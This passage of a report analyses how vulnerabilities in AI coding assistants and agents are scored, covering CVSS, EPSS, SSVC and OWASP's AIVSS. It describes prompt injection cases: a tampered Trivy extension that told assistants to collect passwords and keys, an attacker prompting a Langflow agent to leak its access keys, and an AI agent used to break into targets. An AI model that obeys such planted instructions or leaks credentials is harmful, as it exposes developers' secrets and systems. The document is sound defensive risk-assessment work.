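| With outgoing connections limited to a short list of sites | Confidentiality to Low | 8.3 |
| Without web access, but reading downloaded projects | Attack Vector to Local | 7.8 |
| Unable to edit files or run commands | Integrity and Availability to None | 6.5 |

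(The 9.7 is 0.1 higher than the base score for the same answers because NVD's environmental equation for Scope Changed differs slightly from the base equation.)

When a developer is present, turning off automatic approval lowers the score by at most 0.1, and only under version 4.0. Removing one of the assistant's abilities altogether lowers the score more. An administrator who blocks the assistant from running commands and editing files can lower two impact ratings, regardless of what the developer approves.

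Restricting outgoing connections makes stolen data harder to send out, but Confidentiality should rarely be lowered to None, because even a short list of permitted sites can let data out if an attacker can exploit one of them. In both CamoLeak and the Claude Code leak, the data left through servers that the vendor trusted.

Disconnecting outside services doesn't lower the example flaw's score, because the 8.8 doesn't include damage to them. But an organisation that lets its assistant change a shared repository or publish releases has a reason to raise the score, and FIRST explicitly allows customers to do so with the environmental metrics.

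The common adjustment of lowering a flaw's score because the system is behind a firewall is wrong for coding assistants. FIRST's guide lets analysts change Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent for such systems, and mentions doing this in bulk for whole sections of a network. The change makes sense for a server that waits for incoming connections, but a coding assistant fetches the attacker's page itself, so the firewall doesn't keep the attack out. The bulk change would lower the example flaw's score to 8.0 without reducing the risk.

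### EPSS, the exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue and SSVC

Three other tools can be used to answer questions that the base score does not answer. They apply to software in general, unlike AIVSS, which was proposed for AI agents.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, as stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) explains. Each estimate comes with a percentile that ranks the flaw against all others. The estimate changes as new information arrives, so a value without a date is of limited use.

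CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws for which the agency has evidence of real attacks. A flaw is either listed or not, with no grades in between. Because flaws are added only after they have been attacked, the catalogue can't be used to predict a first attack.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which the user's answers to a few questions about a flaw lead to an action, such as repairing it at once or waiting, instead of a number. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that uses four questions to set repair priorities for US federal agencies. The network security firm runZero says this method is based on SSVC. The questions are whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful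 attacker gains partial or total control.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* states that CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE identifier, which leaves agencies to work out their own exposure. For the most dangerous combinations of answers, agencies must install the fix within three days and look for signs of an intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They can delay the fix for the least dangerous combinations, in some cases until the system's next major upgrade.

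CISA's answers for CVE-2025-53773, reproduced by exploit-intel.com, are that it knows of no exploitation, that attackers can't automate the attack, and that a successful attack gives them total control. On a developer's laptop that nobody can reach from the internet, total control would be the only one of the four answers that points towards urgency, so an agency could presumably give the flaw one of the longer deadlines. There is a stronger case for a short deadline for the Gemini CLI flaw, because CISA judged that attackers could automate that attack.

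The exposure question has the same weakness as the firewall adjustment. An agency that follows the directive literally would classify a laptop as unexposed if it cannot be reached from the internet, even if the assistant on it reads public bug reports.

### What the tools show for coding assistants

The EPSS values for Microsoft's Copilot flaws don't follow their base scores. The highest dated value is 12.09%, in the 94th percentile, which GCVE gives for CVE-2025-53773 on 10 June 2026. That flaw has a base score of only 7.8. STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Extension* (2025) lists a flaw whose adjusted score of 7.7 implies a base score of 8.8, but its EPSS value on 25 July 2026 was only 0.73%, close to the middle of all flaws. STAR Labs shows 0.55% for CVE-2025-64660, which scores 8.0, and 0.41% for CVE-2025-62453, which scores 5.0.

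Readers can easily come across an outdated estimate. For CVE-2025-53773, stack.watch shows 0.57%, STAR Labs 2.56% and exploit-intel.com 5.81%, presumably because each copied the value on a different day. The largest of the four published values is about 21 times the smallest, although the base score has not changed.

EPSS is a forecast, and new information about a flaw, such as a newly listed exploit, can raise it without any attack. The one-day increase that cvelogic.com shows with the 12.09% therefore doesn't prove the site's claim of "growing attacker interest". Microsoft marks the flaw as not exploited and exploitation as less likely, and CISA's answer was also that there were no known attacks. Microsoft also marks CVE-2025-64660 and CVE-2025-62453 as not exploited, and STAR Labs lists no known exploits for the Copilot Chat extension flaw.

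A lack of reported attacks on a coding assistant is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for a web server. Security companies can watch for hostile traffic to servers, but a prompt injection may be one sentence on an ordinary web page, and the resulting commands run under the developer's account. An investigator might find a stolen key in use without learning how it leaked.

People do plant such text, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* collected examples. Attackers have also used coding assistants without exploiting a flaw in them. On 27 and 28 February 2026, a tampered version of the Visual Studio Code extension from the makers of the security scanner Trivy tried to start five assistants on victims' machines: Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro. It ran each one in its most permissive mode and told it to collect passwords, keys and private source code. The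 extension's record has a CVSS 4.0 score of 10.0 and classifies the problem as embedded malicious code. A count of attacks based on the assistants' own CVE records would leave this one out.

### Attacks on Langflow

The best-documented attacks on a related product targeted Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents. Langflow isn't a coding assistant, and it often runs as a server that outsiders can reach. CISA added three of its flaws to the catalogue in less than five months.

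| Langflow flaw | First reported attack in 2026 | Added to the catalogue | Deadline for US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | Within 20 hours of the advisory of 17 March | 25 March | 8 April |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 25 June | 7 July | 10 July |
| CVE-2026-9198 | – | 5 August | 7 August |

The first attackers had no public exploit code to copy and worked from the advisory alone, according to the security firm Sysdig, whose findings appear in Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). A customer who had set Exploit Maturity to Unreported on the day of the advisory would have been wrong by the next day. CISA did not add CVE-2026-55255 to its catalogue until twelve days after Sysdig first saw an attack.

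CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-9198, which both score 9.8, are code injection flaws, so the attacks on them don't show how often criminals succeed with prompt injection. CVE-2026-55255 is slightly closer to the example flaw. It let a logged-in user run another user's agent, and Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the attacker then gave the agent a prompt asking it to leak its access keys. The attacker got in through an ordinary missing permission check, but used the agent's own authority to get at the keys.

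A restrictive configuration on the target stopped at least one attack on CVE-2026-33017, a flaw scored 9.8. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker had an AI agent look for targets and break into them. When the agent failed to exploit this flaw, it looked for others to try. The environmental metrics exist to record this kind of protection, but a blocked attacker may still move on to something else.

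### Whether high base scores mislead

People who think that high scores do harm point to how few flaws defenders can repair. Wixey cites research in which the typical organisation could fix about 15% of its open flaws in a month. He estimates that if 1,000 new flaws affect a company, only 20 to 50 will ever be seen in attacks. A team that fixes the flaws with the highest scores first will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks, and may run out of time before it reaches one that somebody does. Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws with confirmed attacks, down from 38% the year before.

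The most serious flaws in coding assistants tend to score around 8.8, so a team can't use the score to decide which of them to fix first. If most of these flaws never lead to an attack, the team may start to ignore later ones labeled "high".

Defenders of the high scores reply that an assistant has access to a great deal. The Langflow attacker was after keys for AI services, cloud credentials and database passwords, and a developer's machine often holds the same things. EPSS and the KEV catalogue also depend on past attacks, and coding assistants are too new to have much of a history. If attackers can go from an advisory to a working exploit in less than a day, a team that waits for a flaw to appear in the catalogue may be too late. Updating a program on a developer's laptop is also usually much less trouble than taking a busy server offline, so it can make sense to fix a flaw in an assistant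 quickly even if an attack is unlikely.

The score's defenders are right about the consequences of a successful attack, but the score is a bad way to decide which flaws to fix first, as its critics argue. For coding assistants, a high score may be more useful as a reason to change how the tool runs than as a deadline for updating it. An update removes one flaw, while taking secrets out of the assistant's environment limits what an attacker gains from that flaw and from others that nobody has reported yet. A team can do this before anyone knows which flaws attackers will use.

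## Scoring systems proposed for AI agents

Some researchers see problems in CVSS itself, as well as in how security teams use it. They argue that its metrics suit ordinary software better than language models and AI agents, and some have proposed their own scoring systems.

### Whether CVSS can tell attacks on models apart

In an early test, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 published attacks on language models using CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. Their paper, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, covers eight attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injections, poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own restrictions. DREAD averages five ratings, each out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating also covers business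 harm, such as lost money and reputation. The researchers concluded that scores varied little between attacks, and that schemes with fixed sets of answers, such as CVSS, suit these attacks badly.

In the published vector strings, three CVSS metrics barely distinguish one attack from another. Excluding the eight jailbreaks that need access to the model's internals, all 48 remaining attacks have Availability None, 47 have a Network attack vector and 43 need no privileges. But Attack Complexity splits the same 48 almost evenly, into 22 High and 26 Low, and CVSS scores for the eight prompt injections range from 5.9 to 9.3. DREAD scores for those eight have nearly the same average, about 7.1, but about half the spread.

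The method also makes the result hard to interpret. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated every attack, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Averaging pulls ratings towards the middle, which reduces the variation the study set out to measure. The models also tended to repeat ratings. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings under one scheme until the researchers asked for distinct ones. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and questioned answers that looked wrong, so the final ratings partly reflect the researchers' own views.

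Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the method by having the models score nine known vulnerabilities. The models matched the official CVSS string for seven, but those records had been public for years, so the models may have memorized them. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. Two jailbreaks listed at 7.2 have strings that score 5.8, and one listed at 5.4 should be 3.7. Correcting these errors widens the spread of scores.

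Even a sound finding of low variation wouldn't prove that CVSS is at fault. The 56 attacks may really be similar in severity, and nobody has an independent measure to check this. The study is also of limited use for coding assistants, because the severity of their vulnerabilities depends largely on what the model can do. Indirect prompt injection scored 5.9 in the study, while the example flaw, which relies on that technique, scores 8.8. The study's score was based on High attack complexity, a Low loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability.

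### Low scores for malicious add-ons

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) examined 100 "skills" shared on the ClawHub marketplace. A skill is an add-on that contains written instructions for an agent, often with scripts. Of the 100, 78 were labelled malicious and 22 were harmless. Under CVSS version 4.0, the 19 prompt injection skills averaged 3.57 and the five that exposed data averaged 1.84, both "low". Skills that corrupt an agent's long-term memory had the highest average of any category, 4.54.

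*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, argues that CVSS misses threats written in natural language because it has no metric for how easily text can hijack an agent or for how skills combine into a larger attack. CVSS does lack both metrics, but the low averages seem to come mostly from how the researchers applied it.

A language model assigned the metric values in each CVSS vector string, and the scores depended heavily on which model was used. Over the same set of skills, the average score was 0.59 with Mixtral-8x7B and 5.86 with Llama-3.2-3B. The standard formula is the same for both, so the tenfold difference came from the values the models assigned.

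The average for data exposure also looks too low for the harm described. Five skills average 1.84, so their scores total 9.2. A version of the example flaw that only leaks data, with a High loss of confidentiality, scores 7.1 under version 4.0. If one skill had received that score, the other four would total only 2.1. The rater must have judged most of the leaks minor, or chosen other answers that lowered their scores.

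The instructions to the rating model also depart from FIRST's method. They fix Attack Vector as Network and Attack Complexity as Low for every skill, though FIRST expects scorers to determine both from the facts. They also include Exploit Maturity, a threat metric that can lower the score, although the paper calls the results base scores. The rating model only reads the skill's files, so it has little basis for judging whether attacks are occurring, yet it marked a skill called windows-control as Attacked.

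That skill scored 10.0 under CVSS, which counts against the claim that CVSS underrates such threats. Hossain and colleagues report on the project's public leaderboard that 164 skills rated "high" or "critical" under CVSS, but only 48 did under their own agent-specific score. The tampered Trivy extension, which contained instructions for coding assistants to collect passwords, had earlier also received 10.0. CVSS can give malicious instructions a high score when the scorer accounts for their effects.

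Some of the low scores may be right. Sandbox tests in the benchmark confirmed harmful behaviour in only six of the 78 skills, though the tests covered only skills that another scanner had also flagged.

### Harms that CVSS does not count

A stronger objection is that CVSS, read strictly, gives a score of 0 to harm that involves no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the answer could contribute to a death, but the user has read no one's private data, altered nothing and stopped no service. The same applies to abuse, biased advice and convincing falsehoods, unless the scorer treats the bad answer itself as damaged data.

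Mansour Bahar and Wazan had to stretch the metrics in this way. They scored a well-known jailbreak called DAN at 6.5, with Low losses of confidentiality and integrity. Those ratings don't show what the model said or whom it might hurt. The OWASP Risk Rating comes closer because it covers privacy violations, broken rules, financial damage and reputation, but it measures harm to an organisation and gives little weight to outsiders harmed by the answer.

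CVSS version 4.0 has optional ways to record danger to people, but the base score has none. If an attack shuts down a city's water supply, the base score counts it as a loss of availability, as it would a website outage.

The gap is narrower for coding assistants because most of the harm fits the three impact metrics. A new scoring system is therefore easier to justify for chatbots than for the example flaw. Insecure code suggestions fit those metrics less well, since they do harm only if somebody later attacks the finished product.

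### How AIVSS works

The most developed proposal for agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from 2026, starts with a CVSS score and adds points for the agent's capabilities, because OWASP argues that they make an existing flaw more dangerous. In OWASP's example, a database flaw scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

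The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column gives one reasonable set of answers for the example flaw.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Example flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone on production or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 1 |
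| Language | Accepts only structured input | Uses ordinary language to answer questions | Ordinary language directly drives actions | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary within strict limits | Results vary widely, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
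| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Takes part in complex groups | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 1 |

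The assessor then adds up the ten ratings and calculates an uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

$$\text{AARS} = (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{\text{factor sum}}{10} \times \text{threat multiplier}$$

$$\text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{AARS}) \times \text{mitigation factor}$$

The uplift is a fraction of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the total can't exceed 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working example or detailed description exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. If the assessor has no better information, the threat multiplier defaults to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

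### The example flaw under AIVSS

OWASP accepts only CVSS version 4.0 scores as input, so the calculation starts from 8.7, not 8.8. The factors in the table add up to 6.5. With the default multipliers:

$$\text{AARS} = (10 - 8.7) \times 0.65 \times 0.97 = 0.82$$

$$\text{AIVSS} = (8.7 + 0.82) \times 1 = 9.52 \rightarrow 9.5$$

AIVSS moves the flaw from "high" to "critical". Several of the factor ratings are debatable. A developer's laptop is neither a sandbox nor a production system, so Autonomy could be 0.5. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions would get 1 for Persistence. These disputes hardly affect the result, because a factor sum of 2 is enough to bring the example flaw to 9.0. Any assistant that accepts instructions in plain language and has broad tools gets at least 2 from the Language and Tools factors alone.

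The mitigation factor has a much larger effect on the score. Strong mitigations lower the example flaw from 9.5 to 6.4, which is below its CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". Because the factor multiplies the whole sum, a flaw with strong mitigations can score at most 6.7, which is "medium", even if CVSS rates it 10.0.

The threat multiplier has the opposite weakness. If nobody has reported an exploit, the AIVSS score falls only to 9.1, whereas the equivalent CVSS setting lowers the example flaw from 8.7 to 6.3. OWASP defends its high default by arguing that prompt injections are usually plain text that needs no programming, and that AI tools can turn a description into an attack. Attackers exploited Langflow within a day of an advisory, which partly supports this argument, though that flaw wasn't a prompt injection.

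### Less separation between flaws

AIVSS worsens the problem that Mansour Bahar and Wazan reported in CVSS. If two flaws affect the same assistant and have the same factor ratings and multipliers, AIVSS keeps them in the same order but narrows the gap between their scores. For the assistant in the example, the gap shrinks to about 37% of its original size. The flaw that only leaks data scores 1.6 points below the full takeover under CVSS version 4.0, but only 0.6 points below it under AIVSS (8.9 and 9.5).

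The same thing happens in OWASP's own worked examples:

| Risk | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Exploiting an agent that directs others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
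| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The CVSS scores fall into all four bands, from "low" to "critical". Under AIVSS, seven of the ten risks are "critical" and the other three are "high". OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a team following its advice would have seven equal top priorities.

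The last row is OWASP's clearest case of an agent making a minor flaw serious. An attacker gradually talks an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. OWASP rates User Interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation, but FIRST's metric counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. (Mansour Bahar and Wazan corrected the same mistake by Llama in their study.) With User Interaction set to None, the CVSS score rises from 2.1 to 6.3. Correcting this one metric could therefore have produced most of the increase that OWASP attributes to the agent.

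The formula also gives odd results at the bottom of the scale. If a flaw causes no harm and has a CVSS base score of 0, which OWASP's standard report format allows, the assistant in the example still gets an AIVSS score of 6.3. That score reflects only the assistant, not the flaw. OWASP also confuses the two in its advice on minor flaws with large uplifts. It warns that patching without restricting the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk", but a working patch removes the flaw, leaving nothing to score.

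### Whether AIVSS counts the same thing twice

AIVSS adds points for the assistant's broad tools, although the example flaw's three High impact ratings already reflect what those tools can do.

OWASP's worked example of tool misuse counts some of the same agent capabilities in both the CVSS ratings and the agent-specific factors. The agent's ability to execute code is the reason given for rating confidentiality and integrity High, and also for rating the Tools factor at 1. The agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS ratings for subsequent systems, and a similar connection raises the Multi-agent factor. OWASP's instructions lead to this overlap because they tell assessors to consider everything the agent's tools can reach when rating harm to other systems.

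Autonomy partly overlaps with User Interaction, since both depend on whether a person has to take part. They differ when a developer starts a task and then leaves the assistant to work alone.

Non-determinism can lower a CVSS score by making an attack less reliable, but it raises an AIVSS score. OWASP presumably reasons that unpredictable systems are harder to protect, which is fair, but an assessor who follows both documents would lower the score for non-determinism and then raise it again for the same reason.

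OWASP could answer that CVSS can't always reflect additional harm, since a High rating can cover both an agent that leaks one file and an agent that leaks a file and then keeps searching for more for hours. This is the best argument for extra factors, but they would be useful only if they measured that additional harm, and a general autonomy rating doesn't measure how much further an attack would go.

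The double counting has little effect on the example flaw's score. Leaving out Autonomy and Tools would lower it from 9.5 to 9.3. The overlap inflates the scores of minor flaws the most, because each full factor adds 0.77 points to a flaw that starts at 2.1 but only 0.13 to one that starts at 8.7.

### Where the weights come from

All ten factors have equal weight, so using ordinary language as an interface counts as much as controlling a company's cloud servers. OWASP presents no data on attacks or losses to support the equal weighting. It describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report their results.

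OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and describes the results as an external validation signal, although the respondents had worked on the project. The survey asked them to rank the ten risks, not the ten factors, so it can't show whether the weights are right. They ranked access control violations first and put goal manipulation among the top three, yet goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten worked examples. The survey offers little support for the scores, though this comparison is loose because the contributors ranked whole categories and each worked example is a single scenario.

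CVSS also relies on expert judgement, but version 4.0 is based on systematic comparisons, and OWASP has published nothing similar for AIVSS. OWASP warns readers not to average AIVSS scores or give much weight to the decimals, which is good advice for CVSS too.

### FIRST's rules and the question of users

FIRST allows other groups to extend CVSS. The CVSS 3.1 guide describes how an industry can add its own metrics, for example for privacy or safety, while keeping the official ones unchanged. AIVSS largely follows this approach. It takes an ordinary CVSS 4.0 score as input and gives the result a different name, and its documentation includes a warning that the two scores aren't directly comparable.

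AIVSS is weaker on publication. FIRST requires a vector string with every published CVSS score, but OWASP's text makes it optional to record the CVSS score behind an AIVSS result, while its standard report format requires both the score and the string. The report format is the better one to follow, because an AIVSS score of 9.5 on its own could describe a serious flaw in a limited agent or a moderate flaw in a powerful one. The two systems also share band names, so a customer who sees "critical" may not notice which system produced it.

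It is also unclear who should calculate an AIVSS score, because several of its factors, including the mitigation factor, depend on how a customer has set up the agent. A vendor could publish one CVSS base score, but the AIVSS score for the same flaw would differ between a company that runs the assistant in a sandbox and one that lets it change production systems. In this respect, AIVSS resembles the environmental metrics in CVSS, which customers assess themselves.

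AIVSS has well-known supporters, but their support doesn't show that it is widely used. OWASP published it with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the review board includes security officials from Stanford, Harvard and Anthropic. The current version draws on more than 1,000 public comments on the previous one. OWASP mentions organisations that have applied AIVSS over several rounds of assessment, but doesn't name them there. None of the vendors' scores for coding assistants discussed above is an AIVSS score.

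### Keeping the scores separate

Hossain and colleagues chose a different design for their own score, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS). It rates five things from 0 to 3: how easily text can redirect the agent (IFR), how sensitive its data is (DG), whether its actions can be undone (AI), how far the harm spreads (BR), and how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others (CA). The formula is:

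$$\text{SARS} = \frac{2\,\text{IFR} + 1.5\,\text{DG} + 1.5\,\text{AI} + 2\,\text{BR} + 2\,\text{CA}}{2.7}$$

The example flaw would get 3 for everything except the spread of harm, which is 0 if the damage stays on the developer's machine:

$$\frac{6 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 0 + 6}{2.7} = 7.8$$

These weights are also a design choice with no data behind them. But the researchers gave data sensitivity and irreversibility less weight to limit double counting, since both tend to rise with the CVSS impact metrics. They also report SARS next to the CVSS score instead of combining the two, so a reader can see whether a skill is harmless as code but dangerous when an agent uses it, or the reverse. AIVSS gives a single number, which hides that difference.

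Neither system has a factor for what a harmful answer says. Some bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, deal with this by sorting reports before scoring them. Reports that show an attacker gaining data or control count as security findings, while the company judges reports that a model produced forbidden or harmful content separately, as safety findings.

The split between security and safety findings works well for most flaws in coding assistants. The example flaw is a security finding, and CVSS can score it without extra factors. Hidden text that makes an assistant suggest insecure code is harder to classify. It looks like a safety finding because the model has only produced bad output, but an outsider planted the text to weaken someone else's software, as in a security finding. A programme that sorts reports this way needs a rule for such cases, or each team may send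 the report to the other.
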